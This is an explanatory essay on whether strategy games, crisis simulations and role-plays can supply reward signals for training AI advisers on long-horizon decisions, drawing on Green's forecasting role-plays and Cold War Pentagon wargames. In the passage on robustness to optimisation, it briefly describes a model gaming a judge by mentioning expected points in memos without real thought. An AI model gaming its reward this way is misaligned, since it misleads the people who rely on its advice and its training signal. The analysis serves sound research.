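# Can decisions made in games and simulations supply reliable feedback for long-horizon AI judgment?

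## Why long-horizon decisions lack feedback, and how play might supply it

A long-horizon decision is one whose most important results appear only months or years later, such as a government's decision to sign an arms treaty or a company's choice of where to build a factory. AI systems already advise people on such decisions. Training a system to advise well, or checking its advice, requires some way to tell good decisions from bad ones, but real outcomes provide that information slowly and in small amounts. Strategy games, wargames and simulated crises compress years of invented events into a few hours. They may therefore supply the missing feedback, provided that what works in play is similar enough to what works in the real world.

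### How training by reward works

Most current AI systems that hold conversations or carry out tasks are large language models, which are programs that learn to predict text from a huge number of examples. Developers then improve them by reinforcement learning, in which the system attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the system's internal settings to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score is called the reward signal.

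Suppose a model writes eight programs for one exercise, and three of them pass every test. The training algorithm compares each program's score with the average for the eight, then shifts the model towards the three that passed and away from the five that failed. Over many thousands of exercises, these small shifts add up to skill. The method needs only scores that come quickly, take few resources to produce and are usually right, so nobody has to explain what good code looks like. Chess also meets these conditions, because the rules determine who won, the game involves no chance, and a program can play millions of games against itself.

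Strategy in the ordinary sense meets none of these conditions. *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, a summary of expert interviews by the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that researchers can produce a robust reward signal where a solution is easy to check. The consequences of many strategic decisions, however, take a long time to show and are hard to trace to particular actions. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between what AI systems can do on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones.

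### What goes missing when results take years

If an AI system advises a government to join a trade agreement, and the country's economy grows well over the next eight years, it is not obvious what reward the system should get. No score is available until the eight years are over, and by then the developers will have replaced the system many times. The score will also reflect elections, harvests and everybody else's decisions, as well as the agreement.

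Dividing credit among actions is hard even when the whole episode takes place inside a computer. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) identifies this as a major bottleneck in training language models over long interactions. In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) point out that learning is slow when rewards are sparse, as when a long attempt earns a single score at the end. Their examples include very hard mathematics problems, which at least have a right answer.

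Luck makes the problem worse, because a poor decision can turn out well. Suppose one strategy succeeds 60% of the time and another succeeds 50% of the time. At the usual statistical standards (a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real difference), telling them apart takes nearly 400 trials of each. A government can't repeat a decision such as joining a trade agreement that many times. A patient researcher could run that many trials of a two-hour game, or do it overnight if all the players were software. Political scientists have also taken up games because real cases are scarce. *Wargaming for International Relations Research* (Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider, 2022) presents games as a way to study rare events and topics where evidence is hard to observe.

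Another difficulty is that nobody sees where the alternative would have led, such as how the economy would have done outside the agreement. A simulation can show both outcomes, because its operator can save its state, go back and choose differently. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) presents a simulated wholesale business that runs for 90 days. A researcher can restart it from any morning with a different order to the suppliers. Choices also alter the evidence that comes back, a subtler difficulty that the same simulation includes. A shop with empty shelves keeps no record of the customers who would have bought something, so its sales figures understate demand. Similarly, a government that refuses to negotiate never finds out what the other side would have offered.

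Because of these difficulties, developers tend to reward quicker signals that seem to correlate with the result they want. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI and human well-being, says that training rewards engagement or apparent helpfulness because well-being is slow and hard to observe, and that the system can become good at those without achieving the aim. A game score is also a quick substitute, but a game can at least contain delayed consequences, which a user's immediate approval does not.

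### Wargames, crisis simulations and strategy games

A wargame is a game in which human players make decisions in a simulated conflict and face simulated consequences. A computer model of combat that runs without players is not a wargame, and neither is a field exercise with real troops. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) puts the players' decisions at the centre of a wargame, where those decisions affect events and events in turn affect the decisions. NATO's handbook includes feedback in its definition, along with players who make decisions and friction from the game's mechanics. Military officers play wargames to practise command or try out plans. Emergency services, businesses, aid workers and academics also play them.

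A crisis simulation is a wargame about political and military choices in a confrontation between states. Teams usually play assigned roles, such as a head of government with a defence minister and a few advisers. They read a scenario, argue about it, write their orders, and then receive a new situation that reflects everyone's orders.

Strategy games are board and computer games in which players pursue a distant goal under published rules, usually against rivals. Some are about war, and others are about trade or building a civilisation. Most players are hobbyists, but an AI system can take any player's place.

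Adjudication means deciding what happens as a result of the players' moves. The Ministry of Defence distinguishes four methods. Suppose a player sends ten cargo ships through a blockade. Under rigid adjudication, a table of probabilities and a roll of the dice determine how many arrive. Under free adjudication, a referee decides the number from experience. Under semi-rigid adjudication, the referee rolls the dice but may change the result. Under consensual adjudication, the players and referees agree on the result together.

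The method of adjudication determines what an AI system learns from a game's results. Rigid rules are easy to run a million times, but a system trained on them learns the rule-writer's theory of blockades, just as it would learn an admiral's opinions if the admiral adjudicated freely. In *Article Review 157*, a review of the article by Lin-Greenberg and colleagues, Tecott (2022) notes that referees often work under time pressure and out of the players' sight, with teaching or research goals in mind, and sometimes steer a game in the direction they want. The Ministry of Defence warns that even a well-meaning referee who nudges results towards the average can hide how badly a plan would suffer from bad luck.

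People who run wargames are generally modest about prediction. According to the Ministry of Defence, a game can show that something is plausible, but never that it is probable. PolicyEd's *Shall We Play a Game?* (2023), an explainer from the Hoover Institution at Stanford University, describes the main value of games as understanding why players chose as they did, rather than getting better data about outcomes. Data about choices and data about outcomes support different uses.

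### Four uses of the record of a game

A finished game produces choice data, which record what the players did, and outcome data, which record how the game turned out. The simplest use of choice data is imitation. Developers show a model each situation that a player faced and train it to produce the player's decision, which requires no score. In *An Overview of “Obvious” Approaches to Training Wise AI Advisors*, Leong prefers imitating carefully chosen people to training on ratings of wisdom, partly because imitation is easier to check. Developers can ask a living person whether they would really say what the model says, but finding out whether the advice is wise may take long experience of many situations. However, a model trained by imitation copies its players' mistakes along with their skill.

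Outcome data allow a more ambitious approach, in which the AI system plays the game itself and the final result is its reward signal. A system that learns this way can become better than any human player, but the skill it gains is in winning that game.

Developers can also use either sort of data to train a judge, usually called a reward model, which scores or compares decisions to provide the reward signal for another model. A judge trained on choice data learns to favour what experienced players did, while one trained on outcome data learns to favour moves that tended to precede success. A judge can score each decision immediately, without waiting for the final outcome. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes such step-by-step judges as one way to address rewards that arrive late and rarely. A judge doesn't have to be a good player. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) treats acting and judging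 as separate abilities, since a model may recognise the value of an action it would have overlooked when acting.

The remaining use is to observe an AI system in a game without training it. People can see, for example, whether it keeps its agreements or how readily it resorts to force. Those who oversee the system can then use the record as evidence.

### Four links from play to reality

Behavioural fidelity is how closely players' choices match those the real decision-makers would make. Researchers dispute whether wargames are realistic enough to achieve it. Outcome validity is how well a game's score or result tracks whether a decision would have been good in reality. The two are easy to confuse, but a game can have either without the other.

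Realistic play and a reliable score are separate properties of a game. Suppose cabinet ministers behave in a crisis simulation exactly as they would in office. If they would blunder into a war in office, they also do so in the simulation, and a model that imitates them learns the same mistake. Now suppose students play a supply game with accurate distances, fuel consumption and weather. They take gambles that no professional quartermaster would consider, so their choices reveal little about quartermasters, but the score may still be a fair guide to which supply plans work. The two properties are harder to separate in games with a human opponent, where the result of a good move depends on the reply. An opponent who behaves unlike a real adversary can make the score unreliable too.

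Transfer occurs when skills or habits learned in play carry over to tasks outside it. A system might learn to manage scarce resources very well when a game presents them as a row of numbers, then show none of that skill when an official describes a budget dispute in three rambling pages. This could happen even if the game's score accurately measured a real skill.

A signal is robust to optimisation if it stays informative when an AI system is trained hard to score well on it. Suppose a judge has learned from expert memos, and the better memos tended to discuss allies, costs and a way out. Human authors who covered these points had usually thought carefully. A system rewarded by the judge can learn to mention them in every memo without that thought. This is an example of Goodhart's law: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. Leong expects the problem to be especially severe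 when the target is wisdom.

The uses of play depend on these links to different extents.

| Use of play | Data | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating players | Choice data | Behavioural fidelity and transfer; the people whom the players resemble must also choose well |
| Rewarding game results | Outcome data | Outcome validity, transfer and robustness to optimisation |
| Training a judge | Either | The conditions for the data in question, plus robustness to optimisation |
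| Watching an AI system play | The system's own choices | The system must choose in play as it would outside |

### Measuring the links, and multiplying them

A study that tests whether a link holds can be strong in one kind of validity and weak in another. It has internal validity if it correctly identifies cause and effect in its own setting. Suppose a researcher gives a new cyberweapon to a random half of the teams in a crisis simulation, and those teams turn out more aggressive. The weapon is probably the reason. But if all the teams with the weapon were air force officers and all the others were diplomats, the researcher couldn't tell whether the weapon or the profession caused the difference. A study has external validity if its result holds elsewhere. An effect that appears among American students quarrelling over a fictional island might vanish among Indian officials in a border dispute.

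Ecological validity is how closely a study's setting resembles the setting it is meant to represent. Five advisers working round a table with incomplete intelligence and a deadline are closer to a cabinet meeting than one person filling in an online survey. Lin-Greenberg and colleagues, as Tecott quotes them, use the term for the match in behaviour, but it is worth separating the two because a realistic setting does not guarantee realistic choices. Tecott accepts that wargames may be more ecologically valid than surveys but still calls it a leap to assume that players would act as policymakers do when millions of lives are at stake. Realism can also weaken internal validity, since a detailed, absorbing scenario makes it harder to isolate the effect of any one factor.

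Suppose good studies had measured two of the connections. The figures here are invented. Choices in play correlate 0.6 with the choices that the same people make in reality, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Real choices correlate 0.5 with good results. If choices in play have no connection with results except through real choices, the end-to-end correlation is the product:

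0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3

With a correlation of 0.3, choices in play would account for 9% of the variation in results, since 0.3 squared is 0.09. If all the quantities follow bell curves, the decision that looks better in play would lead to the better of two results about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. On the same assumption, adding another link with a correlation of 0.7 would lower the overall correlation to 0.21 and the success rate to about 57%.

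Without this assumption, correlations of 0.6 and 0.5 are compatible with a correlation between play and results anywhere from about −0.39 to 0.99. The true figure could be higher than the product of the two if people think more clearly in a game than under real pressure, because their play would then predict good results better than their conduct in office does. It could be lower, even negative, if play best predicts how much bravado they show in office and bravado leads to bad results.

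Random errors tend to cancel over thousands of comparisons, so a signal that is right 60% of the time can still be useful in training, but systematic errors remain. If a game makes blockades too easy to break, more rounds will reinforce the wrong lesson. Robustness to optimisation can also fall during training, so it can't be treated as a fixed number in the product. A correlation measured in games between people may not hold after an AI system has spent a month looking for ways to raise its score.

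## Role-players who predicted how real disputes ended

Researchers can seldom measure behavioural fidelity, because the people who make real decisions rarely face the same situation as the players of a game. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, addressed this by having students act out disguised versions of real disputes, then comparing each group's decision with what the parties had actually done. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) covered six disputes. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) dropped one of the six and added three more.

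### A water dispute with new names

In 1975 Iraq and Syria came close to war over the Euphrates. Syria had built a dam upstream and begun to fill the reservoir, which reduced the flow into Iraq. Both countries had troops near the border when Saudi Arabia called their ministers to a meeting.

Green renamed Syria Midistan, Iraq Deltaland and Saudi Arabia the Kingdom of Concordia. *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) reprints the materials, a page on the quarrel and a short description of each of five roles. Midistan and Deltaland each send a foreign minister and a military adviser, and a senior minister from Concordia mediates. Midistan's delegates read that their government has acted responsibly in a situation it did not create, while Deltaland's read that their country depends on the river for farming and drinking water.

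Each group of students had to end its meeting with one of three statements: Midistan will release more water, Deltaland has ordered the bombing of the dam, or Deltaland has declared war. Syria, the real country behind Midistan, released water. Nine of the ten groups chose that statement, so nine of the ten forecasts were correct. Picking at random would be right a third of the time.

Green had each student read one role, adopt it, and only then read about the dispute. The groups met in lecture theatres, lobbies and spare rooms, and most had between half an hour and an hour. Players could improvise as long as they stayed in character and kept to the facts. If a group ran out of time, its members wrote down the decision they thought it would have reached.

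Other people forecast the same disputes without acting them out. Some were students who read the material and used their own judgement. Others were experts in game theory, the mathematical study of situations where each party's best choice depends on what the others do. Everyone chose from the same list of possible decisions.

### What the role-players got right

The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts. The analogies column comes from Green and Armstrong, and the others come from Green's 2005 article.

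| Conflict | Random choice | Students alone | Game theorists | Experts using analogies | Role-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists occupy a museum to demand state support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 27 | 29 |
| American football players demand 55% of revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 57 | 60 |
| A manufacturer wants to sell appliances in supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 50 | 75 |
| A telephone company makes a hostile bid for a rival | 25 | 29 | 0 | 8 | 40 |
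| A steelmaker considers buying new plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 38 | 59 |
| An employee contests her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 36 | 60 |
| Two countries quarrel over a river | 33 | 51 | 75 | 92 | 90 |
| Nurses strike over pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 57 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 46 | 62 |

The averages give every conflict equal weight and are based on 105 role-plays, 101 forecasts by game theorists and 354 by students working alone. Few people would have predicted the ranking. Green and his colleague J. Scott Armstrong, of the Wharton School in Pennsylvania, asked 77 academics, students, managers and others how accurate they expected each group to be. The median guesses were 50% for game theorists and 40% for role-players.

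Running several role-plays of a dispute is more useful than running one. When Green used the groups' most common decision as the forecast, the forecast was right in seven of the eight conflicts, compared with three for the game theorists. The exception was the artists' protest, where the government gave way completely but most groups expected a partial concession.

The spread of decisions can also carry information that a majority vote discards. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, recalls a negotiation over journal royalties between a forecasting institute and its publisher. Role-playing gave a 42% chance that the contract would end, while unaided forecasters gave 12%. Agreement was the most likely result under both methods, but the contract ended.

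The experts in the analogies column each listed past disputes that resembled the new one, rated their similarity from 0 to 10, and matched their outcomes to the possible decisions. The researchers used the outcome of the most similar case as the forecast. These forecasts were right 46% of the time, compared with 32% for experts who used unaided judgement. Of the 23 forecasts by experts who had thought of at least two analogies and knew the closest one from direct experience, 60% were right. That subset is small, but the result suggests that good records of real disputes may be nearly as useful as a role-play.

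### Why acting out a dispute might help

A person forecasting alone has to imagine each side's move, the other side's reaction, and the reply to that. Green draws on the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued in 1961 that straightforward analysis could not map every route a conflict might take, whereas a game generates some of them. In the water dispute, a lone forecaster has to guess how Midistan's minister would react to a threat to bomb the dam, while in a role-play somebody has to answer the threat, perhaps with an offer the forecaster would not have thought of.

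Roles also quickly bias people toward their own side. Green cites an experiment by Babcock and colleagues (1995) in which half the participants expected to represent the complainant in a legal dispute and half the defendant. Both groups read the same material but disagreed about what a fair judgment would be. Negotiators with real interests have similar biases, which a detached observer may overlook.

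Imagining each party's point of view improved forecasts very little. Green and Armstrong (2011), in *Role thinking*, asked people to consider how each side would see a conflict before forecasting its outcome. Students of organisational behaviour were right 33% of the time and naval postgraduates 31%, compared with 28% for random choice. Groups who role-played the same nine conflicts were right 60% of the time, which suggests that the exchange between players explains their accuracy.

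Group discussion could also explain the role-players' accuracy, because they talked to one another for up to an hour while most of the other forecasters worked alone. The analogy study offers some evidence against this explanation, since experts who discussed the problem with colleagues were right 42% of the time, compared with 44% for those who worked alone. But only 22 of the forecasts were collaborative, and nobody in those discussions was defending a side. A cleaner test would randomly assign groups either to act out a dispute or to discuss it as neutral observers for the same length of time.

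### Eight conflicts, chosen and described by researchers

The 105 role-plays cover only eight disputes, which limits the evidence that the method works on new ones. Groups that act out the same dispute share its description, roles and list of answers, so their results are not independent. If the eight disputes were a random sample of conflicts, a 95% confidence interval for the average accuracy would run from about 45% to 79%. Treating every role-play as independent would give a misleadingly narrow interval of 53% to 71%.

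The advantage over game theorists is clearer, because role-players did better in all eight conflicts. If each method had an equal chance of winning each conflict, the probability of that would be:

(1/2)⁸ = 1/256 ≈ 0.004

Green reports the same figure from a formal test. The test makes luck an unlikely explanation for these eight results, but it can't correct for how researchers chose the conflicts.

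Armstrong considered whether researchers might prefer disputes with surprising endings, which would put unaided judgement at a disadvantage. He compared the disputes that unaided forecasters found easy with those they found hard, and role-playing reduced errors by about half in both groups. When he left out each dispute in turn, the role-players' average accuracy stayed between 56% and 69% and the game theorists' between 22% and 33%, so the role-players' advantage did not depend on any single dispute.

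Possible bias in how the researchers wrote the cases is harder to check. They compiled six of the eight lists of possible decisions after the disputes had ended, and a writer who knows the ending may unintentionally stress the facts that led to it. The steelmaker in the table is a disguised British Steel, whose board bought two plants. Green wrote in the description that the chairman prefers to buy two, and added in the chairman's own role that he is willing to use his authority to take control of a meeting. The other forecasters could read these hints too, but they may have more effect on someone who has to act on them. Green did take precautions. A professor who had worked at British Steel judged that description accurate, and the nurses' chief negotiator considered the account of their dispute fair.

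The answer key also depended on judgement. Five people who read what had really happened rated how well each option matched it, and in three of the eight conflicts most of them found no option that matched completely. In the nurses' dispute the correct answer was that the two sides had reached a compromise, which covers many possible settlements, and even students working alone chose it 64% of the time. The ranking stayed the same when the forecasts were scored for usefulness from 0 to 10 instead of as right or wrong. Role-players averaged 6.6 and game theorists 4.3, while random choices would have averaged 4.1.

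Some participants could have known how the disputes ended. The researchers asked whether people recognised a dispute and discarded forecasts from those who identified it, including eight from experts in the analogy study. But the football case kept the real names and the year, 1982, when the players went on a long strike. Recognition probably doesn't explain the role-players' 60% accuracy in that case, since students who read the same description without role-playing reached only 13%. The check would have to be much stricter for a language model, which may have read about all of these disputes, and about Green's experiments, during training.

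In 2005, Green dropped the only conflict in which game theorists beat the role-players, by 84% to 76%. In it, a drug company's board had to decide what to do about a drug called Panalba, and no role-player represented consumers or the regulator. Armstrong had argued that such a case does not test interaction because there is no opponent to react. His argument is reasonable and fits the proposed mechanism, but Green excluded the conflict after seeing the scores. With Panalba included, the averages across all nine conflicts are 63% for role-players and 37% for game theorists, so the exclusion makes little difference to the conclusion.

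### The commentaries and later tests

In commentaries published with Green's first article, Paul Goodwin, and separately Ido Erev and colleagues, suggested that game theorists might predict some types of conflict better than others. Green responded by looking for types that game theorists had themselves tried to predict, such as competition for a shared resource and a company's response to a new rival. Game theorists averaged 39% correct on the three conflicts he added, up from 26% on the earlier five. Their results ranged from none correct on the telephone takeover to 75% on the water dispute. Role-players averaged 63% on the same three conflicts.

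The comparison is also a weak test of game theory. Green wrote to 558 addresses for his first study and received usable forecasts from 21 experts, who spent an average of about 40 minutes on each dispute. Students who had taken game theory courses rated how far the experts' explanations applied it, and the average rating was 2.2 out of 10. Formal models might have done better. This criticism does not affect the comparisons with random choice and with unaided students, which matter more for behavioural fidelity.

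Armstrong's commentary is favourable, and he thinks the design was biased towards the game theorists, because they had volunteered and knew that Green would publish their names, while many of the role-players were students in a class who may not have taken the exercise seriously. But Armstrong was not a neutral judge, since he and his colleagues had collected the role-play data for four of the original six conflicts. He also expected reviewers to reject the article, so he told Green, with the journal editor's permission, that it would be published if Green responded reasonably to their substantive concerns.

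Armstrong called for a replication by someone who believed in game theory. Green (2002), in *Embroiled in a conflict*, agreed that this would be valuable but maintained that the criticisms did not threaten his conclusion. No independent team appears to have rerun the role-plays since. The 2011 article extends the evidence to nine conflicts, with a similar success rate, but is by the same two researchers.

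### Matching a decision without judging it

The steelmaker's case shows that correctly forecasting a decision is little evidence that the decision was good. In Green's description, the company's planners estimated that steel would cost $112 a unit with existing technology, $116 if the company bought two of the new plants and $126 if it bought one. They also expected existing and planned capacity to meet demand in most years. Most game theorists predicted that the board would buy nothing, the choice best supported by these estimates. Ten of the 17 role-play groups bought two plants, as the real board did. Those groups forecast the decision correctly, but a model trained to imitate them would learn to decide against the planners' estimates.

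The scoring did not depend on whether the plants later made money. Each role-play ended when the group reached its decision, so it did not cover the years that would show whether a long-horizon decision was good. Role-play of this kind could help an AI system predict what an opponent will do, which is useful when choosing a strategy, but it provides no data on the strategy's later results.

The match is limited even as evidence about behaviour, because Green compared only each group's final choice with the real one. He did not test whether the offers, threats and arguments along the way resembled those in the actual meetings, but a model trained on transcripts of the sessions would learn from those exchanges too. Collecting the final choices also takes many people. The 158 role-plays in the 2002 article used 933, or about six for each recorded decision. Most were students, who were not experts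 in the disputes or used to making such decisions.

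## Crisis games played by American officials

Unlike Green's students, the players in the Pentagon's Cold War crisis simulations were serving officials, some of whom advised the president on the same questions in their daily work. Staff recorded the players' decisions in detail, and the government has since declassified many of these records. Historians can compare one series of games with the war that followed it.

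### Nuclear restraint in 26 games

No leader has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, and the real deliberations about using one are mostly secret, so Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button*, studied the records of 26 American political-military games from 1958 to 1972. Senior political and military leaders took part, and their opponents included states with and without nuclear weapons. The players decided against nuclear attacks, partly because they feared retaliation, worried about their reputations or thought conventional weapons would work better.

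Pauly searched the records for five kinds of reason, and Ludvik (2019) gives the counts in *Article Review 120*. Players mentioned deterrence (fear of retaliation) in 12 games, practicality (nuclear weapons had no useful military task) in nine, reputation in eight, ethics in three and precedent in one. Some games contained several reasons, but deterrence was the only reason mentioned in five games and practicality the only one in one game.

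Ludvik takes the rarity of ethical arguments as evidence against a nuclear taboo, the theory that leaders refrain from using nuclear weapons because they consider them morally forbidden. This inference is questionable because an official who finds nuclear use abhorrent may still talk about military usefulness if colleagues will listen to that. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a history of 1950s games at the RAND Corporation, an American defence research institute, points out that many researchers there had fled or lived through the Second World War and did not take nuclear war lightly.

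Players' restraint is also hard to interpret without knowing the scenario. Pauly's appendix describes one game, POLEX I, only as a crisis in Poland. If it resembled the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956, when NATO stayed out, hardly anyone would have considered a nuclear attack. The game DETEX provides much better evidence. Its designers made small nuclear weapons as attractive and low-risk as they could, and the American players still did not see how using them would deter further attacks.

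Ludvik finds about a quarter of Pauly's classifications debatable, including that of DETEX, which Pauly marked as ambiguous although the players' reason sounds like practicality. These doubts are more about why players showed restraint than whether they did. Staff at the Naval War College later saw the same restraint. Robert Wood, a dean there, describes a large body of games in which players were unwilling to start a nuclear war in the Christian Science Monitor's *Lessons from Naval War college war games*.

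### The Sigma games on Vietnam

Between 1962 and 1967, the Pentagon's Joint Staff ran ten games on Southeast Asia under the name Sigma. According to the Hoover Institution's *To War or Not to War* (2024), a public discussion of the series, a control team of experts refereed the moves of teams representing governments. A game usually covered two to four months of fictional events, and all the players met afterwards to discuss the outcome.

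Sigma II-64 took place in September 1964, a few months before the United States began sustained bombing of North Vietnam. Officials wanted to know whether bombing would convince the government in Hanoi that continuing the war in the South would be too damaging. McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser, agreed to play, according to *SIGMA II-64 Memorandum from W.Y. Smith to Bundy*. Participants in the Sigma series also included John McCone, the director of the CIA; Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force; and General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. According to Kempster (1985), in *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam*, Wheeler led the North Vietnamese team, though accounts of his role differ.

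Kempster's article relies on Robert Johnson, a State Department official who led the wider study that included the game. In the game, Hanoi held out and sent more troops into the South, and play ended with the American team still bombing and South Vietnam in a worse position than ever. *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024) reports that other games in the series went much the same way. After the 1962 game, which began with a crisis in Laos, the recorded lesson was that any American troops sent in would be there for some time. The series also anticipated a deployment of more than 500,000 troops and mass protests in the United States.

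McCone and George Ball, the undersecretary of state, wrote that the games had reduced their confidence in bombing. Ball asked the secretary of state why the government was considering an air campaign that a recent game had shown to be ineffective. But LeMay, Bundy and Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, attacked the games as useless and biased. They complained that the games gave airpower too little weight, and McNamara objected that they emphasized human emotions over rational calculations of damage. Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that the results got past McNamara to President Johnson, but Robert Johnson thought the president had probably read them.

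Even an official who believed the game's results could have favoured escalation. Robert Johnson's committee could not suggest another strategy that might have prevented a communist victory, and policymakers would not accept a negotiated settlement that they expected to lead to one. At the discussion, which the Hoover Institution also summarised in writing, the historian Mark Moyar similarly argued that the president expected the war to be awful but thought that losing Southeast Asia would be far worse. A decision-maker needs to compare options, and the game had shown one option failing without showing that any other was better.

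### What the war could confirm

A game that starts from a government's plans will probably resemble what the government does next. According to the archive's summary of the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Memorandum to Planning Group Members May 19, 1964* (1964), the agency designed the April 1964 Sigma game to test strategies that the United States was already proposing. Admirers of Sigma often point to its dates, but the events they cite were American choices. In the games, US Marines landed at Da Nang on 26 February 1965, ten days before they really did, and a major bombing campaign began in early spring, close to its actual start on 2 March.

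Hanoi's reaction is a better test, because Washington did not control it. In both the game and the war, bombing did not make North Vietnam give up. But the war could not show what would have happened if the United States had withdrawn in 1964 or bombed on the scale LeMay wanted. The games did little to fill this gap, because the American teams relied on air campaigns throughout the series.

The series also did not amount to ten independent tests. The April 1964 game used free adjudication, so experts decided how much damage the bombing did and how Hanoi's position changed. Robert Johnson's committee had doubted from the start that bombing would work. If the people running the games shared that doubt, the results may have reflected expert opinion more than they tested it. The complaint about airpower was therefore reasonable to raise, even though the war went badly for those who raised it.

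One correct forecast should change a careful reader's mind only a little. Suppose that a realistic game would have ended in a stalemate 80% of the time, and that a game which merely repeated its referees' pessimism would have done so 60% of the time. These figures are invented. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should, after seeing a stalemate in the game and in the war, put the probability that the game was realistic at:

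0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6) ≈ 0.57

Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs Hoover's wargaming programme, likewise warns against judging a game by whether it predicted the future.

A model trained on the Sigma records to imitate the American teams would learn to bomb North Vietnam. If the games' results were used as the reward signal, the model would learn to avoid bombing, but it would have almost no evidence about what to do instead.

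### Synthetic experience and indicative knowledge

Players often find these games convincing. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, John McNaughton, a Pentagon official who had recently played in games designed by Thomas Schelling, remarked that the crisis showed how realistic the games were. Perla and McGrady (2011), in *Why Wargaming Works*, try to explain this reaction by arguing that an absorbing game gives its players synthetic experience, which affects them more like real events than like a book or film. Players make choices, bear responsibility for them and have to deal with the results, such as the loss of an important warship.

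Part of Perla and McGrady's case comes from psychology. People briefly believe a story they read, then more slowly sort fact from fiction. In one experiment, students read either a plain account of how George Washington became president or one that made the outcome seem uncertain. Those who read the suspenseful version took longer to confirm that he was the first president, although they already knew it. Perla and McGrady concede that this doesn't prove much. Their historical examples are mixed. The US Navy's games of the 1920s and 1930s helped to train the commanders who won the Pacific war, but a disaster agency's game in July 2004 did not seem to help it respond to Hurricane Katrina.

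This kind of experience can teach a player without being accurate. Perla and McGrady themselves describe how *The Cobra Event*, a novel about biological terrorism, alarmed President Clinton more than official information had. That effect didn't depend on whether the plot was likely. A game can affect its players in the same way, so their conviction that it was realistic is weak evidence of behavioural fidelity.

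Lin-Greenberg and colleagues argue that wargames have more ecological validity than surveys. Tecott lists their four reasons: games absorb people more, elite players resemble real decision-makers, players interact, and they face the consequences of their choices. She doubts that these features make games realistic enough, but she also thinks the article understates the value of games by discouraging researchers from using them for prediction. If researchers can learn what causes a behaviour by repeating games, the games should also help them estimate how probable it is.

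In *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, Rubel (2006), who chaired the Naval War College's wargaming department, is more cautious about what anyone can learn from a game. He calls the knowledge from games "indicative", meaning that a game can point to possibilities and to potential links between causes and effects, but people must judge whether these hold outside it. He also thinks players are more aggressive than they would be in reality, because no real lives are at stake, no subordinate protests at a reckless order, and nothing follows the last move, which produces an end-of-game effect. In Cold War games, players commonly left groups of ships carrying landing forces in exposed positions and lost them as a result.

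Chance causes further trouble when a game takes place only once. Rubel describes a student game in which a small fleet battered a larger one after a run of lucky dice. Each hit required a one or a two on a ten-sided die, so the probability of five hits in a row was:

0.2⁵ = 0.00032

That is about three in ten thousand. Over a thousand repetitions, such a result would be recognizable as an outlier, but a single game provides no other results to compare it with. Free adjudication avoids dice, but directors sometimes decide what situation the next round needs, then work backwards to the battles that must have produced it. Rubel concludes that such games can expose defects in a plan but can't show who would win.

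People can easily mistake the outcome of a game for proof. In a Naval War College game in 2000, a few experts played the national leadership, and the directors pressed them to decide quickly and aggressively. The American side won overwhelmingly, and the official assessment praised the speed of its computer-networked command. Rubel, who had watched the game, thought the leadership had behaved so unrealistically that this lesson was invalid. Such pressure is more serious when a sponsor wants a particular result, as the dispute over Millennium Challenge 2002 shows.

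Defenders of games can use Rubel's point about aggression. If players are bolder in games than in life, officials who refuse to use nuclear weapons even in play would presumably refuse in a real crisis. This argument strengthens Pauly's finding, but it assumes that the bias applies to nuclear decisions by senior people. An official playing in front of colleagues may have a career reason to appear prudent, and no game reproduces the fear of losing a city.

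Rubel still sees value in indicative knowledge. Before the Battle of Midway in 1942, Japanese officers played through their plan, and someone asked what would happen if American carriers ambushed the fleet. The planners ignored the question and did not even add searches in the area from which the ambush later came. Rubel thinks an unwelcome warning like this is often the most important thing a game produces. Sigma's warning about bombing fits his description well.

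A game may support only a conclusion about what could happen. In October 2025, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, held an exercise in which 15 academics, officers, congressional staff and other experts played out a war between the United States and China over Taiwan. The foundation concluded that limited nuclear war could emerge from intense conventional fighting (Heritage Foundation, 2026). It then ran AI simulations based on the exercise. Because the simulations built on the exercise's findings, they are not an independent check and do not justify a stronger conclusion.

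### Whether the players have to be officials

Officials are few and busy, so researchers would like to know whether other people can take their place. Pauly thinks they often can't. Stanford undergraduates who played similar games in the 1960s were much less cautious than the officials. *The Elite Taboo Against Using Nuclear Weapons*, a Belfer Center notice for one of Pauly's talks, adds that the difference matters because the public does not make decisions about nuclear weapons.

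Joshua Kertzer, a political scientist at Harvard, found smaller differences between political elites and ordinary citizens than many of his colleagues expected. *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022) pools 162 pairs of results from experiments that researchers had run on both groups. The two groups usually responded to experimental changes in similar ways. Kertzer also examined decades of opinion surveys and attributed many of the gaps in attitudes more to differences in the groups' makeup, such as education and sex, than to expertise.

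The two findings are compatible, because Pauly compares how cautious people are while Kertzer's experiments compare how they react to a change. Suppose a threat raises support for an attack from 40% to 50% among students, and from 10% to 20% among officials. The effect is 10 percentage points in both groups, so an experiment measuring it could use students in place of officials. But a model trained to imitate the students would attack far more often than the officials would. Similarly, the high rate at which SIGNAL's online players used nuclear weapons may not match the rate among officials.

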